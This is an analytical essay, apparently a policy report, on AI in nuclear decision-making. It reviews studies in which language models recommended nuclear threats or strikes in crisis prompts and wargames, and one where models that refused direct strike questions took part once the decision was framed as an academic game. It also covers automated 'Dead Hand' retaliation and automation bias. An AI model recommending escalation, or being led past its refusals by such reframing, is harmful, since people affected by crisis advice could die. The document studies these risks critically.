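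A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of these escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Google's Gemini gave the same answer five times on 72 per cent of the prompts, while the Chinese model DeepSeek did so on only 25 per cent.

Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Agreement also depended on the subject. Every model nearly always answered no when asked whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

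Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, against 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in strategy, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling it bias. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, including by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek.

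These figures probably overstate how unpredictable a carefully configured model would be. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run and used a setting that adds considerable randomness to the answers. A military user could fix the order and reduce the randomness, and the model would then give the same answer much more often. But that would mostly hide the problem. If a model is almost equally likely to choose diplomacy or a nuclear threat, removing the randomness makes it choose the same one every time without giving the user any better reason to trust that choice.

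Changes in wording would still matter. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let five older models answer in their own words and found that the meaning of their advice varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

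If a model's answers vary, staff who favoured a nuclear threat could rerun or reword the question until the model recommended one, then show the leader only that answer. Requiring staff to record every run would help. But even five matching answers would be weak confirmation, because they come from the same model and share its faults, just as two radars with the same fault could both mistake the moon for missiles.

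### Language models in simulated crises

A single question can't represent a whole crisis, so researchers have also made models play against each other. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind, using five models that are now obsolete. All five escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons.

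In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor at King's College London, had newer models act as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

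Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and that 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic strike on cities. He told Axios that the models crossed the nuclear threshold "routinely" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above | Reached strategic nuclear threats or above | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
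|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column describes only three cases, and only one was deliberate. Payne built random accidents into the game, so a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident then turned into full-scale war. Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war on the fourth turn of a crisis about a feared first strike.

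The 95 per cent figure for tactical use may be too high. Payne counted every action at or above a certain point on his scale, which includes threats to destroy cities as well as actual nuclear strikes, so a model could be counted without firing anything. Press coverage has added to the confusion because another result is also 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which may be only announcements or deployments.

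The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but a concession would usually have lost them territory. In the first-strike crisis, the instructions stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and described the intelligence about an enemy attack as credible. The game could therefore test what a model does after accepting a warning, but it was a poor test of whether a model would doubt the warning, as Petrov did.

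Payne's most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of the games. The crises with deadlines also had more frightening stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Even so, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have badly misjudged its behaviour in a fast one. Claude's behaviour similarly changed with the stakes. It did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis became nuclear.

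Payne ran only 21 games, too few to repeat each crisis many times with the same pair of models. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found suggests that some of his games might have ended differently if he had run them again. The broad willingness to escalate is more believable than the exact percentages, because it appeared in all three models and in the earlier research.

Some specialists doubt that such games reveal much about nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment, so a game with no human players provides data only about the models. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from a strategic literature full of threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to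 use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

This is a convincing objection to using the games to predict what presidents would do, but it is much less reassuring for anyone who might take advice from a model, because the advice would have the same slant whatever caused it. Direct comparison with people is limited. In a 2024 wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same nuclear scenarios as the models, so nobody can say how much more often a model would recommend a nuclear threat than a human adviser would.

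## Removing the human instruction to launch

A leader who takes advice from a language model still has to give the order to launch. Some governments have looked for ways to retaliate without a fresh order, because an enemy might kill the leader before he or she could give one. They can set conditions in advance and let a machine launch the missiles when its sensors detect those conditions. Or they can let authority pass to other people, usually officers in a protected bunker, which specialists call predelegation. The human decision can also disappear without anyone planning it, if the person who must approve a launch accepts whatever the machine recommends.

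| Arrangement | Who decides during the attack | What could stop a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| A machine acts on conditions set in advance | Nobody | Only the conditions themselves |
| Authority passes to other people | Surviving officers | An officer who refuses |
| A person defers to a machine | A leader or officer, in name | That person, by checking the advice |

The Soviet system Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the best-known attempt to make retaliation possible without a living leader. People who worked on it disagree about whether its final step needed a human decision.

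### Perimeter, step by step

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) is based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws on memoirs, interviews and some Soviet documents. These sources and later journalism suggest roughly the following sequence.

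1. The leadership activated the system in a crisis. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, so the leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" that opened the communication channels. The same command allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic shock, light and air pressure as the signs they measured.
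3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership. The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that it would shut off if it could, because living commanders could decide for themselves. His article in *Wired* put the likely wait before it shut off at 15 minutes to an hour, provided that no further sign of attack appeared.
4. If the sensors had registered explosions and the line was dead, the power to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. Thompson spoke of a junior official, and Beudot of three duty officers.
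5. A buried radio antenna sent the order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could then fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first carried a launch order from the Kapustin Yar test site to within radio range of Kazakhstan. An SS-18 intercontinental missile there received the order and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that the radio link worked, but much weaker evidence of how the system would have behaved in a war, because the General Staff knew no attack was under way.

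Perimeter sent launch orders straight to the missiles, so the crews at the silos had no part in the launch. Only the few people in the bunker could still refuse.

### Did anyone in the bunker have a choice?

In interviews for a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995, former Soviet officials disagreed about whether their military had deployed an automatic launch trigger (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). General Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the military had explored the trigger, found it "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing it. Several others said that the military had deployed it but would have switched it on only in a crisis. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog article about the interview with Vitalii Kataev,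 a former Central Committee adviser, describes a system in which commanders could either fire the special rockets themselves or lift a block and let sensors trigger the launch.

Blair describes a system close to full automation, in which a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did everything else. Podvig disagrees. He reports that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s and might have told the Americans when they activated it, but the leadership did not support the idea. He believes the system never operated in that mode, so somebody would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

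Podvig has the better evidence, because some of it dates from the time. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained in an internal paper that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the country already had such a system. The officials who remembered an automatic trigger were speaking years later and may have confused a proposal with the equipment that went into service.

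Even so, Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. If they were instructed to send the order as soon as the equipment showed that both conditions held, their presence would have made little difference.

The officers' freedom to refuse could have mattered a great deal, because something other than an American attack could have met the conditions for launch. If a single nuclear weapon had exploded by accident near Moscow and destroyed the General Staff's headquarters, the sensors would have registered a nuclear explosion and the line to the General Staff would have gone dead. A fully automatic system would then have launched a massive attack on the United States, but an officer might have wondered why there had been only one explosion. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because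 they would have considered it an accident.

The engineers who built the wider Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But a launch after an accidental explosion would have been authorised, and the system would have been working as its designers intended.

### A reason to wait

Thompson argued that the Soviet Union built Perimeter largely to restrain itself. Leaders who received a radar warning might have believed they had ten minutes to retaliate before the attack killed them. If they trusted Perimeter, they could wait to see whether the warning was real.

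Suppose a leader thinks an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and that a real attack would kill everyone able to order a reply. Waiting then carries a 30 per cent risk that an attack will go unanswered, while launching carries a 70 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A backup that works nine times in ten reduces the risk of waiting to 3 per cent but leaves the risk of launching unchanged, so the leader has a much stronger reason to wait.

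This purpose could also explain why Moscow kept the system secret. A secret system cannot deter an enemy from attacking the leadership, but it can reassure the leaders who know about it. Thompson also offered two mundane explanations. Soviet officials were so secretive that they did not tell even their own arms negotiators about the system, and they may have feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, did not know it existed.

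Podvig's account suggests that the pressure to launch early was weaker than Thompson implies. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose instead to retaliate after absorbing an attack. According to one Soviet document, they expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders with such a plan had less reason to fire early to save their missiles. But Burr and Savranskaya report that some defence leaders came to put more emphasis on launch on warning.

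Even leaders who expected enough missiles to survive could fear that nobody would be alive to launch them. Perimeter addressed that fear directly, so Thompson's explanation is plausible as it applies to the danger to the leadership, but less plausible as it applies to the danger to the missiles. It remains an inference about motives, because no known Soviet document states this purpose.

There is little evidence about Perimeter's present condition. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising the system and keeping it on combat alert. Thompson said in 2009 that his sources, many of whom were in a position to know, believed it was still in place, though he did not think it was on hair-trigger alert. Podvig thinks Russia's basic command procedures have probably stayed the same since Soviet times, but he acknowledges that some details may have changed.

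Russia's published doctrine has moved towards launch on warning. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig points out that Moscow may have published these passages to make an attacker less certain of its response, even if it would prefer not to launch on warning. If Russian leaders did plan to launch on warning, Perimeter would do less to reduce the danger of a false alarm, because they would launch before it had anything to detect.

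### American predelegation

The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. According to Blair, senior American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter used almost the same conditions. Blair traced such American arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect. The United States also kept a command post in the air throughout much of the Cold War so that it could retaliate if an attack destroyed Washington. It told the Soviet Union about this command post, but the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter.

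Predelegation keeps a person in the decision, so someone can notice that the explosions do not fit an attack. But it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war through bad judgment, and a surviving commander may know very little about what happened. For this reason, Blair wanted the president to revoke any authority that allowed a launch without the explicit permission of civilian leaders.

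A machine would not add people who could misuse the authority to launch. It would also be more certain to retaliate than an officer, who might decide that killing millions of people would achieve nothing once deterrence had failed. Supporters of automated retaliation want to remove that possibility because it may give a potential attacker some hope of escaping retaliation. But an officer might also refuse to carry out a mistaken launch, and a government cannot easily remove one kind of refusal and keep the other.

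### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) wrote that the American command system dated from a period when Soviet missiles had to travel from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the United States enough time to react. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were shortening that time, and that the existing system might become too slow for a president to make a considered decision and transmit the orders. They suggested an AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, also put the article on its website.

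*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reported this as a proposal to give AI control of the launch button and noted that it resembled the Soviet system. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain a "dead issue".

The proposal is hard to assess without knowing what would trigger the launch. If the machine launched when sensors detected what appeared to be incoming missiles, it would act on every false alarm that its software failed to filter out, and nobody would check whether an attack was plausible. If it waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, false alarms would be much less dangerous. But the speed of the incoming missiles would matter far less, because the machine would always launch after the first of them had arrived. The government would need a command system that could survive the attack, and surviving officers could operate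 it.

The claim about hypersonic weapons is also weaker than it appears. Tracy and Wright calculated that a hypersonic glider would take longer than a fast ballistic missile to travel intercontinental distances. Stealthy cruise missiles are a more serious threat, but an automated system that relied on the same sensors would also miss them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that the lack of training data is as much a problem for fighting a nuclear war as for detecting an attack. The article also cites a provision of the American defence act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop. Fixed rules would need no training data, but somebody would have to write them in advance for every kind of attack. A president writing them in peacetime could not know whether a future explosion in Washington would come from Russia, China or a terrorist group.

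Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They asked whether the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know." They also pointed to China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. These developments strengthen the case for a better command system much more than the case for letting a machine make the decision, because a larger enemy arsenal does not make a false alarm easier to recognise.

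The proposal to remove the human instruction to launch has attracted little official support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in a nuclear launch, and cites an agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024.

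### Orlando's defence of human error

Nathan Orlando argues against automated retaliation on broader grounds in the April–May issue of *Survival*, published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026). According to RTVI's detailed summary, he accepts that a Dead Hand has one great advantage, the certainty of retaliation. It retaliates even if an attack destroys part of the command system, and an enemy who knows this has less to gain from attacking.

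Orlando nevertheless thinks that deterrence depends on human weaknesses. Drawing on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, he identifies its central elements as time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. Fear and doubt make leaders hesitate, which gives them a chance to discover a mistake, but a machine does not hesitate in this way. He adds that AI copes badly with new situations, and that a small departure from the expected procedure could paralyse or deceive it.

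Orlando says that if Petrov had passed on the false alarm of 1983, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, but Podvig finds no evidence that they considered one and thinks they could at most have sent the preliminary command. Orlando's point about new situations still holds without this example, since any nuclear attack would be new to the machine.

Fear may make a leader hesitate, but it can also push a leader to fire while it is still possible, and Perimeter may have existed partly to reduce that fear. Orlando's argument is strongest against a machine that replaces the leader's decision from the start, and weaker against a backup that acts only after the leader has died, since the choice is then between a machine and whichever officers have survived.

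Orlando supports an international ban on launch decisions by AI but says that nobody could guarantee compliance. He also thinks that deterrence would be stronger if a rival suspected that retaliation was automatic, much as "madman theory" holds that a leader who seems irrational frightens opponents. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, similarly argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Yet Orlando concludes that bringing AI into launch decisions would give nuclear powers no security benefit. His two views are compatible if the deterrent effect comes from the suspicion, which a state might benefit from without building the machine.

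### Approving what the machine recommends

A ban on automatic launch would not stop a person from approving a machine's recommendation without examining it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a formal role in the decision to fire, but that role did little to protect the aircraft they shot down.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the soldiers thought they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the soldiers' training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.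 It also found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was in an automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The order was therefore the last human instruction before launch, though the crew did not realise it.

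The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That trust was dangerous because the great majority of the objects in the sky were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

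The two cases do not separate automation bias from other causes. Soldiers who had a minute to decide, faced a silent aircraft and lacked radios might also have fired on a human observer's word. Researchers can separate these causes in experiments by giving the same task to people with and without a machine.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to use a simple flight simulator while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, while the computer was very reliable but made some mistakes.

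| Situation | Students with the computer | Students with gauges only |
|---|---|---|
| The computer failed to announce an event | Noticed about 59% | Noticed about 97% |
| The computer's advice contradicted the gauges | Followed the advice about 65% of the time | Received no advice |

The students with the computer did worse at a task that the others did almost perfectly. They stopped watching for events that the computer had not announced, and they followed its advice even though correct information was in front of them.

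The figures cover only the occasions when the computer was wrong, so they do not show that such aids always increase errors. Suppose a computer misses one event in a hundred and people respond to every event it reports. If they notice 59 per cent of the events it misses, they will miss about 0.4 per cent of all events, against 3 per cent for people who have only gauges. That would be an excellent result in many jobs, but in nuclear warning a rare wrong recommendation to launch could do more harm than all the small improvements prevented.

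The students had nothing serious at stake and might have been less careful than professionals, but experience alone is evidently not a reliable protection. In a related simulator study that the same group published in 1998, nearly every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although other instruments contradicted it.

### Who defers most?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested whether people's deference to AI depends on how much they know about it. They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after a suggestion from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

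Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

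If military officers follow the same pattern, a short course on a new AI system could make them more deferential than no course at all. But the study tested members of the public, who had no training in identifying aircraft and faced no punishment for mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn also note earlier research suggesting that people trust algorithms more cautiously as the stakes rise. The stakes in a nuclear alarm are very high, but there is little time to respond, and the Patriot crews deferred when their own lives seemed to be in danger.

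Deference may change as armed forces gain experience. Horowitz suggests in his 2026 article that the relationship between AI and stability may shift as people learn more about these systems. However, experience with a warning program would come mostly from days without an attack, so an officer who had seen it work correctly for ten years might have learned only that it could recognise when there was no attack.

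### What a person needs in order to refuse

The officer who has to approve a launch needs enough time to examine the machine's advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. With a little more time, the computer's assessment would probably have changed, and the Tornado might have been saved. American warning teams have about three minutes after the first satellite data to make their report, according to Blair's timeline.

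More time helps only if the officer can check the warning against other evidence. In 1983 Petrov could look at the satellite picture as well as the computer's warning, and the picture did not confirm a launch. A modern system that combined every sensor into one display might remove that check, because the officer would see only the program's conclusion and would have to judge it using information from the same program. Designers could keep the raw data available and let a second team assess it without seeing the program's answer.

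Armed forces often require two people to approve a nuclear launch. This protects well against a rogue officer but may protect poorly against a mistaken machine, because two people who look at the same recommendation do not check it independently. If each officer accepted 65 per cent of a machine's mistaken recommendations, the figure from the flight simulator, and judged them independently, about 42 per cent would get past both. If the second officer simply agreed with the first, 65 per cent would. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews followed wrong advice as often as individuals did.

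In the same study, teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in another experiment that participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Armed forces could apply these findings by inserting wrong recommendations into exercises without telling the crews, then counting how many the crews rejected. A crew that never rejected one would be adding very little to the machine's decision, even if regulations required human control.

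Soviet officers learned to doubt their equipment because it often failed. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake. He thinks that operators' low opinion of their warning systems generally helped them to dismiss false alarms. A more reliable modern warning system will produce fewer false alarms, but the officers who receive them will have had less practice in doubting the system.

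Officers also need the authority to act on their doubts. If they must forward every alarm above a certain score, they can express doubt only in the comments they attach. If they can stop an alarm but would be punished for stopping a real one, they may pass on anything uncertain and leave the decision to the president. A workable rule would let an officer mark an alarm as doubtful, or delay it until a second sensor reported, without having to prove the machine wrong.

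Giving the officers in a system like Perimeter the authority to refuse to launch is harder, because nobody above them would be left to correct their decision. Their refusal could prevent an accidental war, or it could leave a real attack unanswered. The government would have to decide in peacetime whether it feared accidental war more than failing to retaliate. Telling its enemies that the officers were free to refuse would weaken the threat of retaliation.

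## How a rival responds to a faster nuclear force

When a government speeds up its nuclear force, its rival may decide that it is now easier to disarm, and may adjust its own forces in response. Those adjustments may put both countries in more danger than the faster force did. Whether they make a first strike more likely depends on how a frightened government weighs attacking against waiting.

### Attacking out of fear

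Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both want peace could still be driven to war by fear of each other. The later version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

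A simple version of the problem needs three costs. Peace costs a country 0, striking first costs it F, and suffering a first strike costs it S. If p is the chance that the rival will strike while the country waits, then waiting costs p × S on average. Striking first looks better when:

**p > F ÷ S**

Suppose F is 95 and S is 100. Striking first is then nearly as bad as being struck first, because the victim's surviving weapons will destroy the attacker's cities. A leader has reason to attack only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 95 per cent. This is because a needless attack would bring a loss of 95, while waiting for an attack that did come would bring a loss only 5 greater than striking first.

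If one side becomes faster, it may expect to destroy more of the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them, which lowers its F. The slower side may expect a surprise attack to destroy its government and command system as well as its weapons, which raises its S.

| Situation | F | S | Striking first looks better if the chance of enemy attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an advantage | 95 | 100 | 95% |
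| The fast side, after its improvement | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The slow side, facing the faster force | 95 | 130 | 73% |

The numbers are invented, and no leader could measure such losses, but the example shows that one side's improvement can lower the threshold for attack on both sides. The slower side has more reason to attack, even though it has gained no new ability to do so.

A secure second strike limits this effect by keeping F close to S. If the slow side has submarines that nobody can find, a faster attack might destroy all its silos but still leave the attacker's cities exposed to retaliation. The slow side's F might fall from 95 to 93, and its threshold to 93 per cent.

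### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling tried to model two rational players driving each other towards an attack and found it surprisingly difficult, even though it seems obvious that the two thresholds would interact. In this spiral, the slow side knows that the fast side has more reason to attack, so it raises its estimate of p. The fast side expects this and raises its own estimate, and so on until one side fires.

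He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking through madness or accident, and assumed that both players knew both chances. The repeated fears then added nothing. Suppose the slow side has a 50 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the fast side a 10 per cent chance. Both figures are below the thresholds in the table, so neither side chooses to attack, and each can work out that the other won't choose to either. If the slow side's figure rises to 65 per cent, it passes the fast side's threshold of 60. The fast side then attacks, and the slow side, knowing this, attacks too, so the result jumps directly from restraint to certain war.

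A gradual spiral appears if fear changes how likely people are to attack, rather than giving them a rule for deciding whether to attack. In Schelling's example, a nervous householder is more likely to shoot a burglar. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too, and the danger grows on both sides.

Suppose each country starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking in a crisis, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack. Both end up at 4 per cent. If the slow side has less time to check its fears and adds 0.9 of a point, its own chance rises to about 6.9 per cent and the fast side's to about 5.5. If both add 0.9, both reach 20 per cent. Once the product of the two rates reaches 1, the chances of attack have no stable level.

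Schelling describes a second way a spiral can start, which requires imperfect warning systems but not nervous people. A government that fears attack can decide to launch on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch in response to a false alarm, which gives its rival a sound reason to launch on weaker evidence too.

Suppose that in a crisis a cautious rule has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch when no attack is coming, and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real attack. A quicker rule has a 4 per cent chance of a mistaken launch and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real attack. If launching on a correct warning brings the same loss as striking first, then with the original losses of 95 for striking first and 100 for being struck first, the quicker rule has the lower expected loss only when the chance of attack is above 79 per cent. With the slow side's losses of 95 and 130,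 that threshold falls to 35 per cent.

A slow side that put the danger at 50 per cent would therefore have no reason to strike first deliberately, since its threshold for doing so is 73 per cent. But it would have a reason to adopt a rule that made an accidental first strike four times as likely. Much of the risk from a faster rival may lie in this range, where leaders still want to wait but their procedures make an accidental strike more likely.

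Schelling's mathematics also suggests that when each government sensibly adjusts its warning rule to what the other has done, both end up worse off, because they are more likely to attack each other than if both had held back. In the symmetrical case, two countries choosing a common level of warning would do best to have none. This conclusion applies to warning systems that trigger an attack. Using warning only to move bombers or shelter leaders would not create the same danger.

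### What the slow side can do

The slow side has several ways to respond, and the model gives a rough idea of their effects.

| Response | Likely effect on the chance of a first strike |
|---|---|
| Higher alert | Lower if weapons move to safety, higher if they only become quicker to fire |
| Launch on warning | Deliberate attack by the fast side less likely, mistaken attack by the slow side more likely |
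| Predelegation | Similar to launch on warning, with a greater risk of unauthorised use |
| Matching the rival's automation | Probably higher |
| A doctrine of preemption | Higher |
| More hidden weapons | Lower |
| More weapons of the same kind | Lower or higher, depending on how they are based |
| Interference with the rival's systems | Higher |
| Negotiation | Lower, if each side can check what the other does |

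A rival may respond by putting its forces on higher alert. Sending submarines to sea and bombers to spare airfields makes them harder to destroy, while keeping missile crews ready to fire at once protects the missiles only if the crews fire them. The other side may find either kind of alert alarming, but dispersal at least gives the government that orders it a reason to wait. Schelling thought the chance of inadvertent war probably rises in a crisis, for both human and mechanical reasons. He added that a state which creates a crisis and escapes war has little reason to think the danger was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. Governments could likewise misjudge an alert as safe because no war followed.

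**Launch on warning and predelegation.** Launch on warning empties the silos before a fast attacker's warheads arrive, and predelegation lets officers retaliate if the president is killed. The attacker therefore gains little by hitting the silos or killing the president, so both arrangements raise the fast side's F. But a launch in response to a false alarm is a nuclear first strike, even if the government that ordered it believed it was retaliating. These arrangements replace some risk of deliberate attack with a risk of mistaken attack, which leaves a state worse off if its rival had no intention of attacking.

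The slower side could buy similar machines so that neither side had an advantage in speed. This would help only if both governments used the machines to gain time rather than to launch sooner.

A faster command network may also be a better target. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised nodes for processing information or giving commands make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An attacker would presumably be tempted to disable a whole force by disabling one node. She also argues that networks that are complex or entangled with other systems increase the risk of inadvertent or accidental nuclear use.

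Horowitz thinks rapid technical progress could make accidents less likely by making the software more reliable, and slow progress could do the same by discouraging armed forces from using it. The risk is greatest in between, when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy a system that still has serious faults. A government rushing to catch up with its rival seems especially likely to deploy such a system.

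A state with a doctrine of preemption plans to strike first once it believes an enemy attack is imminent. This gives its rival a strong reason to raise its estimate of the probability that the state will strike first, and the rival also has to worry about how the state would judge that an attack is imminent. The doctrine might make the rival more careful in peacetime, but in a crisis it makes ordinary precautions, such as sending submarines to sea, more dangerous.

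A rival can also hide its weapons better or build more of them. Hidden weapons are harder to destroy, so an attacker faces more retaliation and the owner does not need to fire early. Building more weapons is a less reliable remedy. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by striking first with what they would lose by waiting, given their forces at the time. They found no undue instability, and concluded that the type and basing of weapons mattered more than the total. Cutting both arsenals without improving their basing would do little good and might make matters worse.

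Larger missile forces on both sides can reduce the danger of a surprise attack, because more of the victim's missiles survive to retaliate. Suppose two countries have 50 single-warhead missiles each, and each missile has a four-in-five chance of destroying one enemy missile. A surprise attack leaves the victim with about ten. If both have 200, it leaves about forty. Schelling made the general point that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. But the arithmetic changes if each missile carries several warheads, because one missile can then destroy several others and a larger force may be a larger threat. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals because of perceived gaps in deterrence, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

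**Interference.** The slow side might try to jam or hack the faster system. If it believed it could stop the rival from launching, its own F would fall sharply, perhaps because of a tool it had never tested against the real system. The opportunity might also be brief, because the rival could repair the fault at any time. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay have argued that a temporary advantage of this kind gives a state a reason to use it before it is lost.

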